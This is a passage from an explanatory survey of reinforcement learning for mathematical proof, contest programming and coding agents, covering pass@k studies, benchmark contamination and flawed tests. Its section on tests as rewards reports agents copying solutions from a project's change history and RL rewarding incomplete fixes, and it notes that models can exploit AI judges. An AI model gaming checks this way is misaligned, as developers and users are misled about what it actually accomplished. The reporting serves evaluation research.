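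*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system modelled on AlphaZero that gets its rewards from Lean. Training required far more problems than people had written in Lean. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a language model translated about a million ordinary problems into Lean, from school level to Olympiad level, and the general training set contained 80 million formal problems. Translation errors matter less in training than in an exam, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement, and Lean can check a proof of it.

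AlphaProof continues to train while it works on the hardest problems. It generates millions of variants of each problem and learns by trying to prove them. Some variants are easy enough to prove, so this test-time RL provides successes to reinforce even when every attempt at the original fails. It also blurs the distinction between training and inference compute, because the system goes through a whole round of training to answer one question.

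At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest problem of the contest. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a system for geometry, it earned a silver-medal score. The computation took days, while human contestants have nine hours.

Lean systems then improved quickly. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates, and that AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12. AlphaProof's 2026 successor, AlphaProof Nexus, works on research problems. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system in which several agents edit the unfinished parts of a Lean proof and call on AlphaProof for smaller steps. Other agents rate the drafts, and the system develops the most promising ones.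 AlphaProof Nexus resolved 9 of 353 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of integer sequences.

In August 2026, *Quo Vadis?* described a shift in AI mathematics from difficult exercises to research problems. By late 2026, AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. RL contributed to these results, but they do not show how much. Nexus combines a prover trained by RL with a search over drafts and a set of rating agents. Aristotle, which reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO, combines a fine-tuned proof model with tree search and informal reasoning. To measure RL's contribution, a developer would have to run the same system without it.

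### Reliability or new ability

R1-Zero's higher AIME score could mean that RL taught the model to solve problems it could not solve before, or only that it made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. Researchers try to distinguish these possibilities by comparing pass@1 with pass@k.

Suppose one model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any given attempt. Its pass@1 is 10%, and its pass@100 is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or 99.997%. A second model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, so it scores 50% on both measures. The first model scores higher than the second when each gets seven or more attempts. If RL turned the first model into the second, its score on ordinary single-attempt tests would rise fivefold, but it would lose the ability to solve half the problems.

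Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a milder version of this pattern in nearly every test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared published RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 with the base models on six mathematics benchmarks, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL-trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

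Yue and colleagues also used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
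| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps more than doubled pass@1 on new problems and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 on new problems by only 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4, while pass@1 on the training problems kept rising. Each step used 128 problems, so the whole run went through the training set about 29 times. Much of the drop in pass@256 therefore looks like overfitting to a small training set, which a developer with more training problems might avoid.

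On the 2024 AIME, the Qwen base model of this size solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once in repeated attempts. A published RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

A model given many attempts can reach a correct answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of finding the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore set aside the AIME problems that the model could occasionally answer without any reasoning, then read the solutions to the hardest of the remaining 18. They could reach a verdict on six problems that the base model had solved, and five of these had at least one properly reasoned solution. For the RL-trained model, the figure was four out of six. The sample is small, but it shows that the base model was not just guessing.

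Yue and colleagues concluded that RL draws on reasoning the base model already has and cannot go beyond it. As further evidence, they checked solutions from the RL-trained model on only two problems and found them among those the base model was most likely to write. By contrast, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, by training it on R1's answers, solved clearly more problems than its base model however many attempts they allowed. This fits their account, because the distilled model learns new ways of reasoning from a teacher with a much stronger base model.

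Even on this account, RL has plenty of room to improve a model. With all six RL algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried, pass@1 on new problems stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Closing that gap would more than double pass@1 without adding any ability as they define it.

### Where coverage grows

Other researchers have found that RL can widen the range of problems a model solves. In the 2025 ProRL project, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual and reported broader coverage than the base model's. Cheng, Huang and colleagues wrote that large gains generally came on tasks where the base model started with low coverage, and their own results were consistent with this. In mathematics, RL usually raised their models' pass@1 but lowered pass@1024. On a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved, both measures rose for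 one of their two models.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues also compared the strategies a Qwen model used before and after RL. They collected 16 solutions from each version of the model to each of 240 questions in several subjects, and had a language model identify the strategy in each solution. RL reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the solutions written after RL used a strategy that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 solutions to the same question.

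That last figure is weaker evidence that RL created new strategies than it seems. If the base model uses a strategy in 5% of its solutions, a sample of 16 has a 44% chance of not including it. RL may therefore have made rare strategies common, much as it brought out unlikely moves in chess.

Whether an ability counts as new also depends on how many attempts a researcher allows. If a base model gets each step of a 40-step proof right 70% of the time, it will complete the proof about once in 1.6 million attempts, so it will almost certainly fail a test that allows 1,024. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model will complete the proof 13% of the time. A researcher using that test would then count the proof as a new ability, even though the base model could already do every step.

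This may be why coverage grows on tasks with many steps and rare success, and shrinks on short problems where the base model can solve most of what it is able to within a few hundred attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) gives some support to this explanation. It measures how often an agent succeeds within a given number of attempts and rounds of tool use. RL expanded what the agents could solve, but only on a small set of problems at the edge of their ability, and the difference appeared only with many attempts.

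### The crossovers retested

Both sides had assumed that the curves really cross. Yang (2026) tested this in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*. Pass@k for neighbouring values of *k* is calculated from the same attempts, so a chance error at one point carries over to the next, and separate error bars cannot show that one model has overtaken another. Yang therefore analysed the difference between the models over the whole curve at once, and counted a crossover only if the RL-trained model was clearly ahead at some number of attempts and clearly behind at a larger one.

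Nine published RL-trained models, including four that Yue and colleagues had relied on, were tested with the usual limits on response length. Only one met this standard, and only narrowly. None did after a correction for the number of models tested. The published curves were therefore weaker evidence than they looked, though a crossover too small for a test to confirm may still be real.

The limit on response length turned out to matter a great deal. Base models tend to ramble, and a response that runs out of tokens before giving an answer counts as wrong. Yang compared DeepScaleR-1.5B, an RL-trained model, with its base model on the same 1,000 problems under three limits:

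| Limit on response length | Base model's responses cut off | RL-trained model's responses cut off | Does the base model overtake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 30.6% | 12.2% | No |
| 16,000 tokens | 15.5% | 1.9% | Apparently, but without statistical support |
| 32,000 tokens | 5.6% | 0.4% | Yes |

The tight limits hid part of what the base model could do. They also exaggerated the benefit of RL at pass@1, because some of the RL-trained model's lead came from finishing its answers within the limits.

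Yang then ran a cleaner test, with 1,060 competition problems, 128 attempts at each and the longest of the three limits. Two 1.5-billion-parameter models, DeepScaleR and ProRL, fell behind their base model, DeepScaleR somewhere between 11 and 61 attempts and ProRL somewhere between 12 and 63. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss. ProRL's result is compatible with the findings of Liu and colleagues, because they reported their gains on tasks where the base model was weak, and this base model was already strong at competition mathematics. But it shows that long training doesn't prevent losses on other problems.

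Yang's explanation for the losses is that RL can have opposite effects on problems that were equally hard for the base model. This differs from the usual account, in which RL makes easy problems easier and hard problems harder. For example, the base model solved each of two problems from the 2024 AIME in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never.

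On average, results on hard problems improved. The loss at large *k* came from 2% to 3% of the problems the base model had solved, on which the RL-trained model kept giving the same wrong answer, often the base model's most common wrong answer. More than 99% of the attempts finished normally, so length did not cause these failures. Even when Yang started the RL-trained model off with up to 4,096 tokens of the base model's correct reasoning, it did not recover on most of these problems.

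A few such problems are enough to reverse the comparison, because pass@k is very sensitive to small probabilities. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If RL lowers the chance per attempt to 0.01%, the chance of at least one success falls to 2.5%. A rise from 1% to 5% on another problem can't make up for this loss, since pass@256 on that problem was already 92% and can gain at most another 8 points.

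*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, though from only one model family and two benchmarks. It finds that RL helps when the model's most common answer to a problem is right, and does harm when the model sometimes finds the right answer but gives a wrong one more often. Repeated attempts are most useful on the second kind of problem, so losing the ability to solve those problems matters most to a developer who can check every attempt, for instance with Lean, and very little to a user who sees only one answer.

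Cheng, Huang and colleagues offer a theory of why this happens. RL makes the model more likely to use strategies that work on the training problems, both on those problems and on others that look similar. If a similar-looking problem needs a different strategy, the model becomes less likely to use it. On this theory, more varied training problems should reduce the losses.

Yang's controlled experiments suggest that small models don't easily avoid this problem. Models trained from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with four versions of GRPO fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts per problem on 3,000 new problems, and were still behind at 4,096. A version trained by SFT stayed ahead throughout.

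The retests support a weaker claim than Yue and colleagues made. RL on competition mathematics mostly makes a model more reliable, but small models also stop solving a few per cent of the problems that the base model could occasionally solve. The 7-billion-parameter results suggest that this loss is avoidable. None of these experiments comes near the size of R1-Zero, let alone the models of late 2026, so they can't show whether RL at that scale is limited to what the base model could already do.

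### Random rewards and contaminated benchmarks

Both sides of the dispute over pass@k assume that the reward causes the model's improvement. In 2025, Shao and colleagues cast doubt on this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were correct. According to the summary in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse.

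A random reward contains no information about the problem, so the increases and decreases in probability it causes should cancel out on average, but they don't. One explanation is that GRPO limits how much a token's probability can increase, and this limit restricts rare tokens more than common ones. Even random updates therefore shift the model towards what it already does most often. For this Qwen model, that included reasoning in the style of computer code, which is correlated with correct answers.

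The other main explanation is contamination, which means that the test problems were in the pretraining data. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. Llama 3.1-8B did so in 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) concludes that the surprising gains came mainly from problems the model had memorised. To test this, the researchers generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that correct rewards produced lasting gains on these problems, while random and incorrect rewards did not.

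*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found further support on LiveMathBench, which it used as a test free of leaked problems. Accuracy rose only slightly under rewards unrelated to correctness, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. This suggests the model had only learned to format its answers as expected. The newer Qwen3-8B showed the same signs of memorisation as Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

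Both explanations can be right. Contamination explains where the correct answers came from, and the drift explains how a random reward could bring them out. But *Checking the Checkers* also describes research that found that the drift was too small to matter and that random rewards improved models outside the Qwen family. It leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, limits and models. Contamination best fits the pattern across tests, since the gains from random rewards largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, which took place after Qwen2.5 came out.

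This matters beyond one experiment because much public research on RL uses Qwen models. Tan and colleagues based their scaling law mainly on Qwen2.5, Morris and colleagues used a Qwen model for their 13-parameter result, and most of the models in the pass@k dispute are Qwen models or derived from them. If a Qwen model can gain 21 points from random rewards, a similar gain from correct rewards on an old benchmark is weak evidence of what RL taught it. The shallower slope that Tan and colleagues found for Llama may partly reflect the same problem.

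Contamination can also distort the pass@k comparison. A base model that has memorised some solutions will occasionally produce them, which raises its score at large *k* and makes RL appear to narrow the model's ability. Yang's cleaner test, which removed problems that overlapped with DeepScaleR's RL training data, does not rule this out. The remaining problems came from contests and collections that were public before Qwen2.5's release, so the base models could have seen them in pretraining.

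The evidence for RL in mathematics is strongest on problems newer than the model's pretraining data. DeepSeek removed about six million mathematical texts from that data because they overlapped with test questions, but Guo and colleagues admit that their filter would miss paraphrases. The 2024 AIME took place before the data's July 2024 cutoff, so R1-Zero's score on it, the model's best-known result, is open to some doubt. The 2024 Chinese national high-school Olympiad took place after the cutoff. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, while DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model built on the same base model, scored 43.2%.

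## Programming contests and software-engineering agents

A computer can check a program by running it, even though most programming tasks have no single correct answer to compare against. Contest organisers have long scored submissions by running them on hidden inputs, within time and memory limits, and checking the outputs. The same tests can provide a verifiable reward for RL. A program can use any method to earn the reward, as long as it produces correct outputs within the limits.

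The two contests with the most published AI results use different rules, as Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) explain in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*. At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), contestants work alone on six problems worth 100 points each. Each problem has subtasks with different input limits, so a slow or partly correct program can still earn points. At the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three get credit for a problem only if a single program passes every hidden test.

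Agents that edit a repository, the files behind a piece of software, need a second kind of test to check that their changes haven't broken anything else. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the benchmark SWE-bench scores these agents. Each task is a real problem reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. One set of tests fails on the original code and passes once the agent has fixed the problem. The other set, called regression tests, passes both before and after a good fix. The agent can't see either set, and it succeeds only if every test passes when it has finished.

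### Contest results

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), from OpenAI, compares general RL with a strategy engineers built for contests. OpenAI simulated contests from the website Codeforces, which rates competitors on a scale similar to Elo.

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 |
| o1 | 1,673 |
| o1-ioi (o1 with more RL on programming) | 1,807 |
| o1-ioi, dropping programs that fail the public tests | 2,092 |
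| o1-ioi with the full contest strategy | 2,214 |
| Early version of o3 | 2,724 |

For the 2024 IOI, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask. The contest strategy grouped programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem. On Codeforces, extra RL on programming added 134 points to o1's rating, and the contest strategy added another 407. The early o3 scored 510 points higher than o1-ioi with that strategy, without using a contest-specific strategy itself. It had learned to check some of its solutions by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its outputs with those of the faster solution.

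At the 2024 IOI, o1-ioi scored 213 of 600 points. On the same problems, o3 later scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. With 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, o1-ioi would have scored 362, so it could already write programs good enough for a gold medal, but its selection strategy could not reliably identify them. OpenAI also helped o3 a little by generating 1,024 programs per problem and submitting the 50 that had used the most inference compute.

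Codeforces ratings have no maximum, so the Codeforces result is better evidence of continuing gains than an AIME score close to 100%. It does not show how much the rating rises with RL compute, because OpenAI did not publish the RL compute used to train the early version of o3, and longer reasoning also contributed to the increase.

At the 2025 ICPC World Finals, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). A contest score reflects pretraining and inference compute as well as RL, so it cannot show how much RL contributed.

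Ficek and colleagues at Nvidia measured the gains from SFT and RL separately. They used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write 1.2 million worked solutions to contest problems, then ran SFT on a 30-billion-parameter model with them. Its score on the 2025 IOI problems rose from 21.7% to 46.7%. RL, with a reward of 1 for passing all tests, then raised it only to 48.5%. Without SFT, 30 steps of RL raised the original model's score from 21.7% to 24.9%.

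This is weak evidence against RL at larger scales. The chosen version had trained for 39 steps of 1,024 rollouts, or about 40,000 rollouts, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero. The model that wrote the worked solutions had presumably learned to reason through RL, so SFT probably passed on some of RL's benefit. Ficek and colleagues also point out that each rollout, which could be up to 255,000 tokens long, earned a single pass/fail reward, which gave the model little to learn from.

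The model gained much more from a hand-built search, which raised its score from 291 points to 468, above the gold threshold of 438.3. The search generated up to 200 programs, submitted 10 different ones, used their scores to guide the next round, and repeated this five times. A contest-specific version of a larger model scored 535.4 on the 2026 problems in an unofficial run under contest limits, compared with 498.27 for the best human. Nvidia trained the general version of that larger model without RL specifically for contest code, but started from a model that had already learned from verifiable rewards.

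*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier Nvidia project that reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems by generating programs with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and selecting among them. OpenAI's result therefore shows that large-scale RL can replace one hand-built strategy, but search is still very useful to developers who have done less RL.

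### One agent training run in full

An agent may take a hundred or more steps on a task before anyone can score its work. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) describe a training run on such tasks in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. They work for Surge AI, which sells training tasks to AI companies, so they have an interest in a good result. They started from Kimi K2.7 Code, which has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion per token, and trained it with RL alone.

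The training set had 1,700 tasks written by experts. In 1,000 of them, the agent changed a real repository. In the other 700, it had to produce something specific in a working command-line environment. The reward was the share of the requested checks that the result passed, provided that no regression test failed:

$$R = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\text{requested checks passed}}{\text{all requested checks}} & \text{if every regression test passes} \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

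An agent that passed 3 of 12 requested checks earned 0.25. An agent that passed all 12 but broke an existing function earned nothing, so it could not gain by breaking old features to add new ones. The command-line tasks had no regression tests, so only the first line of the formula applied.

At each step the model made eight attempts at each of 16 tasks, and GSPO used the rewards to update it. Each attempt, including the output of every command, had to fit in the model's context window of 262,144 tokens. The run went through the tasks about once, in 108 steps, for a total of 13,824 attempts. It used 64 Nvidia H200 GPUs and trained only a small add-on to the model. The attempts therefore totaled at most 3.6 billion tokens, whereas DeepSeek pretrained V3-Base on 14.8 trillion.

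| Benchmark | Tasks | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 changes to existing repositories | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | 113 new features | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 command-line tasks | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 harder command-line tasks | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 tasks revised from version 3 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 complete systems, with limits of up to 10 hours | 5.0% | 25.0% |

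Each score after RL comes from a single run, and some of the benchmarks are small. On SWE-Marathon, the number of tasks solved rose from one to five. On DeepSWE, the starting model scored 26.5% in Surge's own test and 31.0% on the public leaderboard, so differences of a few points can arise without training. The pooled gain is clearer. If RL had made no difference, the chance of a gain this large would be less than one in a thousand. The gain remained significant (p = 0.004) on the three independent sets of tasks released after Surge had collected its training data.

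The gains also carried over to two harnesses that the model had not trained with. A harness is the software that gives an agent its tools and instructions. The tasks in SWE-Marathon, such as building a working copy of an existing product, were longer than any training task. These are all programming tasks, so the results don't show that the gains extend to other subjects.

RL mostly taught the model to finish work it could already nearly do. Before RL, the median failed run on DeepSWE passed 86% of the tests for the new feature, and 84% of the failed runs broke nothing. In the pairs of runs that Mehta and colleagues read, the model after RL covered more of the written requirements and based its own tests on them instead of on the code it had just written. The median number of steps on DeepSWE fell from 150 to 98. The model's near-success before RL may explain why fewer than 14,000 rollouts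 had such a large effect, even though each one carried very little information compared with pretraining text.

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova et al., 2025) describes a run by the cloud company Nebius that started from a much lower success rate. The initial model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, solved 11.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that experts had checked. The model's main difficulty was writing commands in the right format. The researchers ran it ten times on each of 7,249 training tasks and used the 6,548 successful attempts (about 9%) for SFT. This raised the score to 20.5%, and RL then raised it to 39.0%.

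RL also raised pass@10 from 43.0% to 58.4%, so the agent became more reliable without solving fewer tasks in ten attempts. In mathematics, losses usually appeared only with more than ten attempts, so they remain possible here. On newer tasks from May 2025, pass@1 rose from 22.5% to 36.5% in the first stage of RL. In the second stage, longer rollouts of up to 131,000 tokens added 3.3 points on SWE-bench Verified, but the May score fell slightly to 35.0%.

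### What gets harder as tasks lengthen

An agent's rollout takes more resources than an attempt at a contest problem, partly because it needs its own copy of the software environment. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the training system must set up this copy before the rollout and reset it afterwards. Eight attempts at each of 64 tasks require 512 environments running at once. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that such runs took six to eight days on 64 A100 GPUs, or roughly 9,000 to 12,000 GPU-hours, for a model with only 14 billion parameters.

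Developers can cap the length of rollouts, but this limits what an agent can learn. *VerlTool* (2025), a system for training models that use tools, allows 20 minutes for each rollout and 90 seconds for each interaction within it. Microsoft AI's median software-engineering rollout takes 93 minutes, more than four times VerlTool's limit for a rollout.

Models also succeed less often on longer tasks, so more groups of attempts fail completely, and a pass/fail reward gives the model nothing to learn from those groups. Kimi scored 1.4% on Terminal-Bench 3 before RL. At that rate, about 89% of groups of eight attempts would fail completely if every task were equally hard. Surge's partial credit avoids much of this waste because it can still rank eight failed attempts by how many checks each one passed.

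A single score for the whole rollout also becomes less informative as the number of steps grows. An agent may find the right file, diagnose the bug correctly and then break something on its last edit, and a pass/fail reward penalizes the correct steps along with the bad edit. These misplaced penalties should average out over many attempts, but each attempt takes a lot of compute when rollouts are long.

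Several research teams have therefore tried to score parts of a task. *SWE-MILE* (2026) assigns credit at milestones, and *SWE-TRACE* (2026) grades the process with a rubric. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* has the model compare its finished rollouts with one another, which made training take about 20% longer. These methods give the model more to learn from, but they depend partly on judgements that may be wrong, and a model can learn to exploit an AI judge.

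### The supply of environments

Pretraining could use existing text, but someone has to build most RL tasks. SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies selling RL environments in January 2026. A copy of a website for agents to practise on often cost about $20,000, and OpenAI had bought hundreds, which implies that it spent several million dollars. Developers can reuse an environment to train later models, which lowers the cost per rollout.

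Coding environments were in the greatest demand. SemiAnalysis believes that buyers acquired some defunct startups to turn their private code into new tasks. Public code is plentiful, but little of it makes a usable task. SWE-rebench, a public collection, started from about 450,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a repository. Filtering left only 21,336 tasks, each with a clear description, a suitable change and tests that failed before the change and passed after it.

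Golubev and colleagues used a third of that collection for the Nebius run. They ran the tests 50 times to remove any that gave inconsistent results, and left out tasks with unclear descriptions or very large changes. The remaining 7,249 tasks are 1.6% of the original pull requests.

Developers can also make tasks by adding bugs to working code, for example by having a language model introduce a subtle error or by undoing an earlier improvement. *SWE-MILE* reports that SWE-smith, which works this way, has produced tens of thousands of tasks. For comparison, DeepSeek trained V3.2 on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, according to SemiAnalysis. Synthetic bugs are easy to produce in large numbers, but fixing them is narrower work than adding a feature or choosing a design.

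Expert-written tasks can cover that kind of work, but they take much more labor to produce. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that developers who maintain the software spent more than 40 hours on each task in its benchmark. At 40 hours each, 1,700 such tasks would take 68,000 hours, or about 34 years for one full-time developer. If the supply of suitable tasks grows more slowly than RL compute, models will repeat the same tasks and their scores will level off sooner.

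### How tests fail as rewards

A test suite checks only some of what a program should do, so it can reject correct solutions as well as accept bad ones.

OpenAI measured the first kind on SWE-bench Verified. It chose the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests loaded a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the task, so a working solution that used a different name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour missing from the description. For example, one task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.

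The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the full benchmark. If the rest are sound, a model that solved every sound task and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, so part of the slowdown is due to bad tests limiting how high a model can score.

Contamination also made the scores unreliable. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of these, the hidden tests required a particular parameter name, and the model's reasoning included that name from the release notes for a later version of the software. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks and showed fewer signs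 of contamination.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation later in the year. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an audit assisted by AI agents found 27.4% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks to be broken, while human engineers found 34.1%. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may have come from weak tests, which the agents judged to be the main problem in 4.1% of all tasks and the engineers in 9.4%.

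Weak tests are probably worse for RL than overly strict ones. If the tests accept an incomplete fix, RL makes incomplete fixes more likely. If the model attempts a task eight times and every attempt fails because the tests require a particular function name, the model learns nothing and the developer wastes the compute. Strict tests also do harm when one attempt happens to use the required name, because training then favours that attempt over others that may have been just as good.

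Even a correct fix may be unsuitable for real use. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified repositories to review 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. After adjusting for inconsistent reviewing, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. METR made the adjustment because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes they reviewed, all of which the projects had originally accepted.

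After the adjustment, acceptance by maintainers was about 24 percentage points lower than the test scores. Maintainers rejected some changes over style or project conventions, but others because they broke other code or did not fix the problem. Unlike a typical human contributor, the agents had no chance to respond to feedback. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the gap may be smaller for newer models. METR found weak signs that the gap was growing, because acceptance rose more slowly than test scores, but this trend largely disappeared when METR compared only the best model available at each time.

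Agents can also pass tests without solving the task themselves. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from a project's history of changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. In RL, copying a solution would earn the full reward, so the model would learn to do it more often. Developers can remove the history from the environment, but they have to discover each such loophole first. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that the coding company Cognition repeatedly used earlier versions of the model to strengthen its tests during development.

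### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Cognition built FrontierCode to test whether code meets the standard that METR's maintainers applied. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented the first version in June 2026. Open-source maintainers write the tasks and grading criteria. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, grading uses hidden tests and a rubric that covers behaviour, damage to existing features, style and project conventions. In version 2.0, a solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and all other solutions receive a weighted score.

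Version 2.0 also leaves more for the agent to work out. Cognition contrasts this with a Terminal-Bench 4 task whose instructions specify the required behaviour, the excluded features and how the hidden checks work. In FrontierCode, the instructions might mention a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a related part, and a thorough developer would find and fix both.

These changes lowered scores unevenly. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch in October 2026 with 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1. Grok 4.7 fell from 47.6% to 28.6%, and Kimi K3 from 44.2% to 17.7%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The best models still get only about half the available score on a test of usable code changes, a year after OpenAI's system solved every problem at the ICPC.

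This difference is consistent with RL's need for explicit criteria to reward. Contest problems state everything that matters, and Surge's training tasks list each requirement. A maintainer's expectations are often unwritten, so a developer has to turn them into criteria first. FrontierCode shows that this is possible, though it took 40 hours per task.

### How much of the progress comes from RL compute

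SWE-2 provides a useful test, because Cognition trained it from Kimi K3 with RL. On FrontierCode 1.1, RL raised K3's score by 5.8 points. On version 2.0, SWE-2 scored 6.2 points more than K3, so the gain survived the stricter grading, though Cognition made both the model and the benchmark. K3 had already been through extensive RL for coding agents, and Cognition's gains look small beside those of Surge. Measured by the share of remaining failures that RL removed, they are close:

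| Benchmark | Surge, from Kimi K2.7 Code | Failures removed | Cognition, from Kimi K3 | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 31.0% to 43.4% | 18% | 68.5% to 73.0% | 14% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% to 82.0% | 45% | 88.3% to 92.8% | 38% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0.0% to 7.6% | 8% | 21.5% to 27.3% | 7% |

Cognition also tripled its number of environments and subtracted a cost penalty from the reward, and the two companies probably used very different amounts of compute. The table is evidence that extra RL still helps a strong coding model, but it doesn't show how much performance improves for a given increase in RL compute.

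OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes o1's 8.6-point gain over its preview version on SWE-bench Verified to additional RL compute. An early o3, trained with much more compute, gained a further 22.8 points. Both results predate OpenAI's finding that the benchmark was contaminated, and the models may have differed in their training data and use of tools. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes long, log-linear improvement from its RL recipe. This suggests regular gains but does not establish how steep they are for software agents. In ScaleRL's joint run on mathematics and code, performance on code approached its ceiling much more slowly than performance on mathematics.

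In an announcement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, Meta says it "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks" for Muse Spark 1.2 and used more varied environments. It does not say how much of that compute went to RL. Meta also trained the model together with its new coding agent, Muse Code, and used selected successful runs, a method similar to Nebius's SFT stage.

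According to DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code*, the score rose from 76.2% to 82.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, from 53.0% to 59.3% on DeepSWE, and from 68.3% to 70.6% on 440 tasks from Meta's own code. The smaller gain on Meta's own code could mean the new training suited the public benchmarks better. Meta has not published a comparison that separates the effect of compute from the effect of its other changes.

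## Board games, video games and self-play

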